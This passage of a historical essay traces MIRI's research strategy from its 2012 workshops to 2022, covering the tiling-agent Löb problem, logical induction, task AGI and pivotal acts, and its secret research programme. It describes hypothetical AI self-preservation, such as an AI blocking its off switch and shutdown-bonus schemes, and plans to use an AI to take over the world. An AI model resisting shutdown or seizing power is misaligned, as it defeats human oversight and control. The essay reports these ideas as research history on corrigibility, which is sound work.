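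In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) wrote that it used to run the Summit and teach reasoning alongside its research, but now did only research. It also planned to put less effort into publicity, because groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to warn people about AI and had prestige that MIRI could not match.

MIRI planned to do mainly mathematical research. It thought very few people could do good work on AI strategy, and newcomers found it hard to catch up because the experts had written so little down. Some of the philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could state them clearly. MIRI hoped to turn these into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done for information in 1948. A clearly stated mathematical problem, however, could interest a mathematician who didn't care about AI.

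This made recruiting much easier, because MIRI no longer had to start by persuading gifted people that AI might kill everyone. But the people it attracted this way had not shown the commitment or caution that Muehlhauser wanted in a team.

The first research workshop ran from 11 to 18 November 2012. MIRI (2013) lists four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Herreshoff, Yudkowsky's former apprentice, was by then working at Google, as was Bárász. The participants produced a new kind of probabilistic logic. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser was delighted that the mathematician Tim Gowers had commented on the draft within hours of it going online. The second workshop, in April 2013, had twelve participants.

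MIRI expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each, so twenty would cost about as much as one researcher for a year. It treated them as cheap experiments in how to get research done, and preferred to see some results before hiring anyone. This helps explain why it saved more than half its income that year. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that it had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its previous years together, which was a big improvement, although the earlier total was very small.

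The old plan had not disappeared. In an interview published in January 2013, MIRI asked Yudkowsky what he would tell a mathematician who might have the skills for "a Friendly AI team" (MIRI 2013). Workshops were also a good place to meet such mathematicians.

### What the mathematics was for

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics to discuss MIRI's strategy. One was Holden Karnofsky, who had reviewed the institute the year before. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript.

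Karnofsky asked whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself or to publish results for others. Yudkowsky said the mission was to "just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could solve all the remaining theoretical problems in building a Friendly AI, and to find enough money to pay them. The work didn't have to happen in "MIRI's basement", but it did have to happen in a project that had from the start been far more concerned with safety than any AI project at the time.

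He had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly one. A few parts might be reusable. If an AI checks every proof it receives, for example, it doesn't matter what sort of program suggests the proofs, unless that program is clever and hostile enough to break out. But he was very nervous about any part that chose changes to the AI's own code based on whether similar changes had worked in the past.

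If he was right, published mathematics would help only those other projects that designed their AI around it, so MIRI's work could have almost no effect on a careless rival.

Muehlhauser's reasons for doing technical work did not require MIRI to build anything. He thought somebody had to begin, and nobody else would. He expected the work to teach him things about strategy that he could not learn without doing it, such as how easily an attempt at Friendly AI might produce something worse than an AI indifferent to people. Technical problems also attracted cleverer people, and he wanted some of them to think about strategy too. He was starting a reading group for workshop participants on the draft of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI.

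Karnofsky thought the problem was much too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He thought it needed to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working on it. Even they would need better AI tools before they could get far. Yudkowsky replied that he could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an ordinary general AI five years earlier.

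He gave this answer because he thought about 10 per cent of the work was finding the right goal and 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so rigorously that the goal survived self-improvement. Researchers who solved the whole problem openly would therefore publish a great deal about how to build AI, and a careless developer could use that material and ignore the work on finding the right goal. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back dangerous technologies, often with governments in control. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians would understand AI, because he thought it was harder to grasp than engineered viruses.

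They also disagreed about who could do the research. Yudkowsky complained that people who invented schemes for Friendly AI rarely asked how the schemes might fail, although computer security specialists do this routinely. He couldn't fully explain what skills he looked for in a researcher, and said he would have written them down as exercises if he could. Amodei pointed out that the argument was circular, because all the evidence that other people lacked these skills came from a field that hardly anyone else took seriously. Steinhardt thought MIRI shouldn't judge newcomers by their first hundred hours of proposals.

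That seems a fair criticism of how Yudkowsky had recruited for ten years. Candidates couldn't train for a test he couldn't describe, and he couldn't easily find out how many good people he had turned away. He did say that Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who had spent many weeks on MIRI's problems, might be acquiring the skills through practice.

### Proofs and tests

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how anyone could know that an AI was safe. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust, and doubted that methods based on logic would ever scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees as long as their assumptions held. For example, if somebody draws a thousand balls from a well-mixed barrel and none is bad, the next one is very unlikely to be bad. But he thought an AI that became superintelligent would be in different conditions from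 those it was tested in, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

Even if the tests had been drawn from the same situations the AI would later face, they would have been inadequate for a program that rewrites itself. Passing 10,000 independent tests without a failure gives 95 per cent confidence that an AI fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. An AI that makes a million changes to itself at a failure rate of one in a million would still be expected to fail about once, which is too often.

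Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it stops pleasing people. Amodei and Steinhardt thought this AI was implausibly badly designed. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, and that a program that broke whenever this happened would never become powerful. Amodei suggested that many dangerous AIs might make some crippling mistake about the world before they could do much harm.

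Yudkowsky replied, much as he had argued against Hibbard, that the programmers in his example had made a mistake, but the AI had not misunderstood the world. With beliefs, he said, "reality bites back". If an AI believes that objects fall upwards, its plans fail and it can find the error. But if a tenth of its goals change, no prediction fails, and the other nine-tenths give the AI no way to tell that anything is wrong.

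This was his best argument, and Steinhardt accepted part of it. Steinhardt thought a capable AI would learn what people want in order to predict them, but agreed that it would still need a reason to act on that knowledge. He called this a real problem but said people would have plenty of incentive to solve it before AI became superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected the answer to be the same in another thirty years.

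Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, above all that rewriting the AI would not add a new chance of error each time. He did not hope to prove what would happen in the outside world, which he agreed was a bad fit for logic. Engineers already prove that parts of computer chips work correctly, because transistors behave in a regular way that logic can describe. His hope therefore depended on building an AI whose reasoning was equally easy to describe. He also said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because the inside of an AI was easier to understand than he thought.

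### Why an AI cannot simply trust its successor

MIRI's best-known research problem concerned the proofs an AI would need before rewriting itself. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. The AI has designed a faster successor that will also act only on proofs in T. Before switching the successor on, the AI must prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

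It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because a cleverer program will think of actions that have not occurred to it. It has to reason in general. The successor will act only if T proves the action safe, so the present AI needs T to prove this statement about every action:

*If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.*

The statement means only that anything T proves about safety is true. To reason about programs and proofs, T has to be at least strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system that strong can prove a statement of this form only if it can also prove the second half on its own.

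The proof is short. Take a terrible action, such as closing every road in the country for ever, and let C be the claim that this is safe. Suppose that T can prove "if T proves C, then C". Now write a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then C." (Kurt Gödel had shown how to write such sentences in arithmetic.) T can then reason like this:

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it has proved L. L and that fact together give C. So if T proves L, then T proves C.
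2. If T proves C, then C is true. This is the statement we supposed that T could prove.
3. So if T proves L, then C is true. But that is exactly what L says, so T has now proved L.
4. T can check that it has proved L. By step 3, C is true.

T has proved that closing every road is safe. The argument used no facts about roads, so it works for any other action. If the AI's rules allow it to trust its own proofs in this general way, it will approve every action and its safety check is worthless. If they don't, it can't approve a successor that reasons as it does, however good the successor is. The Gandhi story depends on an AI being able to recognise a safe change to itself, which Löb's theorem makes difficult for an AI that insists on proof.

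One remedy is to give each AI slightly weaker assumptions than the one before. Let T1 be T with the added assumption that everything T proves is true, let T2 be T1 with the same assumption about T1, and so on. An AI that uses T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, which can approve one that uses T98. After a hundred replacements, the AI uses plain T and can't approve another like itself. Starting with a higher number only postpones this. It is also strange that each new version is supposed to be cleverer but has to reason from weaker assumptions.

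The November 2012 workshop explored another approach, giving up complete certainty. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a formal language of this kind cannot define its own truth. The problem comes from sentences that refer to themselves. For example, suppose a system assigns every sentence a probability, and consider the sentence "the system assigns this sentence a probability below one half". If the system assigns it 0.4 and has access to that assignment, it can infer that the sentence is true and should assign it 1. If it assigns 0.6, it can infer that the sentence is false and should assign it 0.

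In Christiano's logic, the system can assign the sentence a probability of exactly one half, but it can know its own probabilities only approximately. The margin of error can be as small as anyone likes, but it can't be zero. The system then knows that the probability is extremely close to one half without knowing which side it falls on, and the contradiction disappears. Yudkowsky found this very intriguing, and thought a solution to the Löb problem might look something like it. But the result showed only that such probabilities exist. It didn't provide a practical way for a computer to calculate them, or for an AI to approve its successor.

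Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote up the problem in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI", which MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) lists as one of six new papers. But in October, Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that the problem might never come up in a real AI. He valued it because it was clear enough for other people to work on and gave them a way to start thinking about programs that reason about themselves. Steinhardt had heard him say before that it was not a big obstacle, but had assumed he still considered it a small one.

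Such problems were scarce. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky thought he had to solve perhaps half of a problem, or even 80 per cent, before he could hand over the rest. Amodei thought a good description in English would be enough for academics, who were used to putting problems into mathematical form. Yudkowsky said he knew of other things that nobody could do even with unlimited computing power, but he could not state any of them as precisely as the Löb problem.

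MIRI was far from ready to build an AI. Thirteen years after its founding, it could not describe, even on paper, an AI able to approve a replacement as good as itself. It also did not know whether solving that problem would bring it closer to a real design. Yudkowsky said it was plausible, though "kind of sad", that all the work on the problem would teach them nothing about how an AI should reason about itself.

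### The agenda of 2014

In January 2014, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI had trouble reaching other researchers mainly because its culture and communication style differed so much from theirs. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the conversation. Steinhardt suggested starting from what engineers already accepted, that badly designed systems cause harm and that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were unenthusiastic about that framing.

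Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, then wrote a technical research agenda for MIRI. It covered how an AI should model a world that contains the AI itself, how it should make decisions, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. It also covered uncertainty about mathematics, how to make an AI accept correction, and how an AI might learn what people value. A mathematician or computer scientist could work on any of these problems without joining MIRI or agreeing to keep secrets.

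Uncertainty about mathematics is probably the easiest to illustrate. Suppose an AI has to bet on a digit of pi that it has no time to calculate. A sensible AI would give each of the ten digits a 10 per cent chance, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so by that theory the AI should already be certain of the answer. The same difficulty arises whenever an AI has to predict what a program will do without running it, and that program might be the AI's own successor.

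In 2016 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues published a method called logical induction, which treats an AI's probabilities as prices in a market. Suppose the AI gives each of a thousand digits of pi a 20 per cent chance of being even. For each digit, a trader could pay 20p for a ticket worth £1 if the digit is even. The tickets would cost £200 and pay out about £500. Logical induction sets the prices so that no trader a computer could run in a reasonable time can make unlimited money while risking only a fixed amount. The AI therefore learns to recognise patterns in mathematics before it can prove them.

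Soares had allowed five years for serious progress on any of the agenda's problems, and thought logical induction had achieved it on two, or perhaps three. The new approach had succeeded in attracting a researcher to MIRI who solved a problem and whose solution others could read and check. But logical induction is far too slow to run in practice, so it belongs to the theory of how an ideal AI would reason.

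MIRI argued that people should understand how an AI ought to reason before they build a powerful one. This was hard to explain to outsiders. Staff at Open Philanthropy later spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a more detailed case for such research, but did not feel they had captured MIRI's views. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, an appeal to donors, lists MIRI's goals for the field and its goals for the organisation under separate headings. The 2011 plan had treated outside researchers mainly as people who might join the institute's own effort.

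### From a sovereign to a task AGI

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. It was what Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that acts in the world on its own judgement of what is good. In the October 2013 conversation Yudkowsky said he had more or less set this proposal aside because it was too difficult for the time being. Over the next few years he came to favour aiming first for a task AGI, which would do limited jobs that its operators chose.

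Yudkowsky wanted a task AGI to perform a pivotal act, a single action big enough to remove the danger of someone else building a hostile superintelligence. If it only designed better batteries, somebody else would still build a dangerous AI a year or two later. It might instead stop anyone else from creating one, or help to copy human minds into computers and run them fast enough to do decades of research in a short time. People could then decide what to do about the long-term future without a deadline.

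He had already hinted at this in October 2013. He imagined researchers who roughly understood what the ideal AI would look like but were too unsure of themselves to run it. They might instead build a weaker version that depended on human supervision. He said they should use its abilities "to get out of that state", not to rearrange the galaxy.

Participants disagree about when the plan changed. One remembers a deliberate switch in about 2016 but isn't confident of the date. Another, who arrived later, thought of a limited AI as the practical aim and of the sovereign as a useful test case for theory. Wei Dai used an AI tool to search old web pages and found a page by Yudkowsky on task-directed AGI dated June 2015. That suggests Yudkowsky had changed his mind by 2015, and that MIRI's researchers may have followed over the next year.

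The new goal made part of the problem easier. An AI with a limited job doesn't need to know everything people value, provided it affects little else and stops when its operators tell it to. But it is hard to make an AI that will let its operators stop it. Yudkowsky had tried to interest Steinhardt in this problem at the end of the 2013 conversation. If an AI is designed to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks, being switched off would leave the stack shorter, so the AI would have a reason to put its own hand in the way when a person reaches for the switch.

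Steinhardt suggested a rule that the AI must always shut down when it receives a signal. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would obey the rule and still block the hand reaching for the switch, so that the signal never came, and Steinhardt agreed. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't work well either. Suppose it expects 100 points for finishing the stack and 10 if somebody switches it off halfway. With a bonus of 50 for being switched off, it would get 60, so it still resists. With a bonus of 120, it would get 130, so it tries to get someone to press the switch. A bonus of exactly 90 makes it indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working or to give its successor one.

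Steinhardt thought researchers would have to solve other problems first, including how an AI should reason about a world that contains it. MIRI's 2014 agenda included the problem of making an AI willing to accept correction, which researchers have found hard to solve ever since.

A task AGI also brought back a problem that Yudkowsky had tried to avoid in 2004, when he decided that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. Its operators would have to choose a pivotal act that would affect everyone. Wei Dai thinks Yudkowsky's first two plans, to build an AI as fast as possible and then to build a sovereign, were both seriously wrong, so people should have been slower to trust the third. The third plan still required a very careful group to reach powerful AI before anyone else, which had become much harder to imagine by 2015.

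### DeepMind and OpenAI

In January 2012 Muehlhauser considered building a Friendly AI first a possible strategy if few others were trying to build general AI. That condition soon failed. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to create general AI, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million or more, over 500 times what MIRI spent in 2013. OpenAI followed in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges.

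The rivals also used methods that MIRI had largely ignored. In the October 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions of numerical connections, were still around but had "lost". Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky thought the newer kinds were at least easier to understand than the older ones. Two months later, DeepMind described a neural network that learnt to play several Atari video games from the screen image and the score.

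In October, Yudkowsky had said that no AI could watch a person play a video game and work out what that person was trying to achieve. DeepMind's program did not refute this, because it received the score and didn't have to work out any goal. But it did show that a company could make rapid progress with programs whose reasoning nobody could read, let alone prove correct. If general AI came from such programs, MIRI's designs would arrive late. MIRI would then have to apply its results to systems that other people had built without them, which Yudkowsky had never thought likely to work.

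People still argue over how much the institute did to create these rivals. Legg had debated Friendly AI with Yudkowsky in 2008. By the usual account, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel became one of their first large investors. Jaan Tallinn, another of the institute's main donors, also invested. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

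Altman knew first-hand why he helped to found OpenAI, but he was writing years later, in a short post that teased Yudkowsky for speeding up the technology he feared. He had no first-hand knowledge of DeepMind. Its founders were already looking for money when they met Thiel and might have found it elsewhere, though few investors took general AI seriously in 2010. So the institute probably helped DeepMind to start sooner. Wei Dai believes that the institute's own plan to build an AI provoked others to compete, but that is harder to show. The introduction to Thiel fits better with Steven Byrnes's view that publicity for the subject mattered more.

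By 2016 MIRI was dividing its research time between the 2014 agenda and a new programme under Jessica Taylor on AI systems more like those companies were building. Soares described this as a natural result of hiring people with their own ideas, and denied that MIRI had changed its strategy.

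## 2017 to 2020: a research programme kept private

In 2017 MIRI changed its strategy and began a new research programme that depended on writing software. It hired engineers for the programme and soon stopped publishing most of its results. By the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in the programme, and outsiders still know little about what it contained.

Human-level AI had begun to look closer. In 2012, no staff member who gave an estimate expected it before 2045. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that its leaders said general AI would probably arrive in less than 20 years. MIRI also had more money than before, so it could try something new without dropping its 2014 agenda.

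### Reasoning backwards from a good outcome

In its appeal to donors that December, MIRI (2017) started from a good long-term future and asked what would most likely have led to it. It then asked the same about each answer, until it reached something that people could work on at once:

1. Humanity works out what a good long-term future would be, and brings it about.
2. To avoid deciding this in a hurry, it first needs a stable period.
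3. The period can be stable only after somebody ends the danger that an AGI will cause a catastrophe.
4. Ending that danger takes some powerful new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get the technology in time is to have a task AGI develop it.
6. So somebody has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with the fewest abilities that will do the job.
7. The builders need a lead over their rivals and a detailed understanding of how their system thinks.
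8. They can have that understanding only if AI researchers choose designs that are easy to understand from the start.

Some readers misread "minimal" as a recommendation to do a minimum of safety work. Rob Bensinger explained on MIRI's behalf, in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, that developers should make the system as safe as they could and also leave out every ability it did not need. For example, an AI that designs molecular machines must know chemistry, but it may not have to predict how its operators will react to its plans. An AI that never thinks about its operators is less likely to deceive them.

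MIRI did not say who would build this AI. It thought the builder might be anything from a small Silicon Valley start-up to a large multinational collaboration, but the project would need tight security, closed research, enough resources, a commitment to the common good and a "trustworthy command". Bensinger explained that this last phrase meant partly that managers without technical knowledge could not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code. Yudkowsky had worried about managers in 1999 too, but then he was afraid that a board would stop the engineers from running the AI.

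MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions. It took on only the last step itself and meant to share what it learnt with the leading developers. At least two people nevertheless read the list as MIRI's own plan. Bensinger replied that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI", and wrote in another discussion that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop".

In October 2013 Yudkowsky saw little hope in handing results to an unrelated project just before it finished its AI. MIRI still thought that most kinds of AI could not be made safe after they were built without years of delay, but it now hoped to reach developers before they settled on a design. By 2017, however, DeepMind and OpenAI were already building their systems with neural networks, so MIRI would have had to offer them an alternative good enough to make them switch.

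MIRI had promised to explain more of this strategy, and a reader, Issa Rice, asked when it would. Bensinger answered that some of the subject was sensitive and the staff had repeatedly failed to write about it in a way they felt comfortable publishing. Rice then pointed out that MIRI had also never explained its earlier change of plan, from building a sovereign directly to building a task AGI first.

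### An alternative to deep learning

In November 2018, *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) described the new research in general terms. The research came from ideas that Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein each had, and Fallenstein had started on an early version about three years before.

The researchers wanted a replacement for gradient descent, the method by which companies train neural networks. A computer measures how wrong the network's answers are, works out how a small change to each of its millions of numbers would affect the error, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The result may work very well, but nobody chose the numbers or can interpret them. Soares also feared that the network would acquire goals its makers had not trained it for, much as humans, whom evolution selected for having descendants, came to like ice cream and use birth control.

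He called the replacement "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". He wanted it to be as widely useful as gradient descent and much easier to understand, though not necessarily as fast or efficient. He did not expect it to classify pictures of cats any time soon. He also did not want to return to 1970s AI, in which programmers wrote a machine's knowledge as explicit rules.

MIRI has not published a design, but an invented example illustrates its aim. Suppose a company uses a neural network to plan its delivery routes, and the network sends a lorry through a hospital car park. The engineers can look at all the numbers in the network and still not know why. Now suppose the planner instead has separate parts for listing possible routes, estimating how long each will take and picking the fastest. The engineers can see that it has no information about hospitals. They can also check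 that its search covers only routes, and not ways to control the traffic lights.

A route planner like this is easy to build, but nobody knew how to build a general intelligence that engineers could inspect in the same way. One of the questions Soares offered to recruits was how to limit, without loopholes, the amount of optimisation inside a program. For example, engineers might limit the planner to comparing 1,000 routes. But if the part that estimates travel times compares 1,000 traffic forecasts for each route, the planner makes a million comparisons that the limit doesn't cover.

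Soares called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. As a child he had wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight is zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too, but later mathematicians worked out which operations on infinite quantities make sense, and now a student can learn the answer. Soares thought that people were still as confused about words such as "optimisation", and about the idea of aiming an AI at a task, as mathematicians in 1700 had been about infinity.

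Unlike the work on the 2014 agenda, this research involved a lot of programming. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, and they wrote much of it in Haskell, a language in which the computer checks a program for certain mistakes, such as adding a person's name to a distance, before running it. Type theory, the mathematics behind such checks, also makes much stronger ones possible. In some systems a programmer can state that a function always returns a sorted list, and the program passes only if it contains a proof of this. So the researchers could hope to write programs and prove things about them at the same time. That November MIRI also announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

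At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers over two years, most of them software engineers. Soares wanted people as good as Google's better programmers and said they did not need "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". This was a much lower standard than in 2009, when Yudkowsky did not think Google was good enough to recruit from. Soares explained that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual kind of mathematician, but could now make progress with good engineers from many backgrounds. By December 2019, MIRI had eight more research staff than two years earlier, and a ninth was about to start (MIRI 2019).

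### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", a result stayed inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release it. Soares's two main reasons were the danger of helping other developers and the wish to work faster.

Soares explained the danger by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Ordinary computer arithmetic might store one third as 0.333. Interval arithmetic stores it as a range, from 0.333 to 0.334, and multiplying by three gives 0.999 to 1.002, which is certain to contain the right answer. This is more trustworthy than ordinary arithmetic but slower, so publishing it would not help anyone build a more powerful AI. But people relied on probability theory to develop programs that can recognise a cat, even though the theory can't do so by itself. Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's results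 would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

He believed that secrecy would also speed up the research, because MIRI's people had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely when they had agreed to keep a discussion private, since they could have an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. Secrecy would also save the time spent explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders, few of whom seemed to benefit much. Soares compared these ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could not express it mathematically. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell reduced it to a few equations.

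These are reasonable arguments, but Faraday published his experiments, and Maxwell learnt from reading him. If someone at MIRI did work like Faraday's, its policy made it likely that only people it had already hired could build on that work as Maxwell did.

Soares admitted that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits, get less outside criticism, give less help to other researchers and have less to show its donors. He said this was why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. In 2012 a critic had pointed out that secrecy conflicted with fundraising, but by 2018 donors were giving enough without seeing the results that MIRI could keep them secret.

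The secrecy also applied inside MIRI. Taylor remembers learning almost nothing about the secret projects. She remembers that she and others were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, and to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Soares says this practice grew out of requests from researchers who wanted privacy, and that he offered to help because they were spending so much time arguing about the rules. Taylor remembers hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and complaining about it.

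People outside MIRI had to take a lot on trust. For example, Soares mentioned in one sentence of his 2018 post that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem of how an AI can trust its successor, which had been MIRI's best-known problem in 2013. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", but that he was not putting much time into writing papers.

### The programme "largely failed"

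In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new research, but some disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told supporters that it was scaling the programme back and looking for "new angles of attack".

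Soares did not know why the programme had failed. He thought that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the subject might simply be too hard, or that the theory behind it might be wrong. He was stopping partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left. If the programme needed another 30 years and other people were going to build general AI in 15, it would be useless even if every idea in it was right. He thought MIRI would do better to look for something with a small chance of being ready in time.

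That reason depends on a forecast as well as on the research. In 2018 Soares wrote that people at MIRI disagreed widely about how long they had. Someone who expected general AI in 50 years could have continued the work after seeing the same results. Some of the staff did try to rescue it, others moved to new experiments, and some left MIRI because it was giving up the research that suited them.

After the failure, MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen, and did not expect their next project to look like the ones that were popular elsewhere. They considered supporting several lines of research at once, or committing to a new one if they found one that seemed good enough.

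MIRI continued its work on the 2014 agenda alongside the private programme and made some of it public. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical way to divide a situation into an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one can consider. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the rest, so outsiders can't use it to judge the private work.

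Without access to the private work, nobody outside MIRI can tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, whether another group would have seen a way round the obstacle, or whether the results were ever dangerous enough to justify hiding them. Other researchers may be repeating MIRI's mistakes because they can't read about its failed attempt. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee confirmed that it had closed its research for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. That fear applies much less to an approach that does not work, unless MIRI thought somebody else might get it working.

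### Habryka and Taylor on what the programme was for

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in 2025 when Wei Dai wrote that MIRI had planned to build an AI "to take over the world". Habryka had spent years around MIRI's researchers and remembered them trying to solve alignment and build up the field. But he understood the four or five years of confidential research much less well, and thought MIRI might have been trying to build an aligned AI itself during that time.

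Taylor answered that MIRI had at least been advising people to think seriously about using an AI to take over the world. She remembered discussions in the office about pivotal acts, such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, her colleagues told her that a pivotal act had to be much bigger, and they thought it needed an AGI.

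Habryka saw an enormous difference between planning to do such a thing and telling whoever built a powerful AI that they ought to do it. He did the second all the time. Taylor replied that she had not claimed MIRI meant to do it alone, and that the confidentiality made it hard to know how much power MIRI thought it had. Habryka could not rule out that MIRI had intended to build such a system, but he thought it unlikely and objected to people treating it as common knowledge. By the end they disagreed mainly about how to describe MIRI's intentions, which neither of them knew.

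Taylor's 2021 essay contains stronger evidence. She recalled that the task at MIRI was to create a complete theory of Friendliness, which would help "us" develop Friendly AI faster than everyone else combined was developing AGI. MIRI's advantage was supposed to be that its people were "actually trying". She also wrote that Soares often talked about the need for a plan to make the whole future go well. In one version, a limited AI would design nanotechnology, which would be used to copy a human mind into a computer, and a small group including that copy could then take over the world.

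Soares replied that Taylor was honestly reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him. By "we", he said, he had meant humanity, not MIRI. The nanotechnology plan was his best concrete idea at the time, and he had never been very confident in it. He wanted every group working on AGI to think about pivotal acts in the same specific way. Taylor answered that she hadn't meant to imply that the small group had to be MIRI, and added a note to her essay.

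This clarifies what Soares says he meant by one plan, but it does not address Taylor's memory of a race to develop Friendly AI, which she attributed to people around MIRI in general. Soares separately recalled telling her that MIRI would have better luck solving alignment first and persuading the big AI companies afterwards, but he did not recall talking about competing with them. Taylor thought the difference was small, because MIRI then counted some research on how to build AGI as part of alignment. Neither is an ideal witness. Taylor was writing four years later about a period that had been very painful for her, and she left when the secret projects were just starting. Soares had helped run the programme and was still in charge of MIRI.

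### How close it came to the old plan

MIRI's secrecy was stricter than in the 2000s, when the institute talked about withholding dangerous results but had few of them. MIRI's 2019 appeal suggests that eight new researchers doubled the team to about sixteen. That was more than the handful Yudkowsky once wanted, and MIRI did not expect all of them to be geniuses. It still asked for people who shared its values, but it no longer described a search for the few people on Earth who could be trusted with humanity's future, probably because it was hiring researchers to write experimental software rather than to switch on a superintelligence.

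By 2017 the research had moved back towards building AI. Logical induction had been too slow to run, but the researchers now wanted a method that would run and was general enough to do what gradient descent does. They hoped it would eventually lead to ways of making an AI safe for limited tasks, so they were not trying to carry out CEV. Still, anyone who found such a method would have had a large part of what they needed to build an AGI.

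MIRI was clear and consistent in public that it did not intend to build AGI itself. Bensinger denied that it was trying to develop AGI, and Soares wrote of passing the understanding on to "those who will need it". Yet if the research had succeeded, only people at MIRI would have been able to use it, and every large developer would have had to abandon working systems to adopt it. Soares was willing to share unfinished ideas with a project that had the right motives and took security seriously enough, but MIRI had said in 2017 that no fully adequate project existed. MIRI might then have had to either help create such a project or become one, and its official purpose still allowed it to build an AI "as necessary".

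Wei Dai guesses that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to take part in building a world-altering AI and the most influential. That would explain why Habryka and Taylor formed such different impressions. The programme ended before MIRI had anything to build, so its leaders never had to agree on their intentions.

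## 2021 to 2026: no more building, and a call for a halt

After its private research programme failed, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for another plan and explaining its views to other researchers, but it did not find a plan that its leaders believed in. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should help it "die with slightly more dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem either, but at least knew that it hadn't.

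He measured dignity by the odds of survival. A project earns one point each time it doubles those odds. Raising them from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 earns as much as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1, and ten doublings would bring 1:1,000 to about 1:1. So people still had a reason to work on something that would almost certainly fail. He recalled that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50 per cent.

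The essay's heading called this MIRI's new strategy, and its ending partly presented the essay as an April Fool's joke. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the heading and the ending were jokes.

### Why a careful team would fail too

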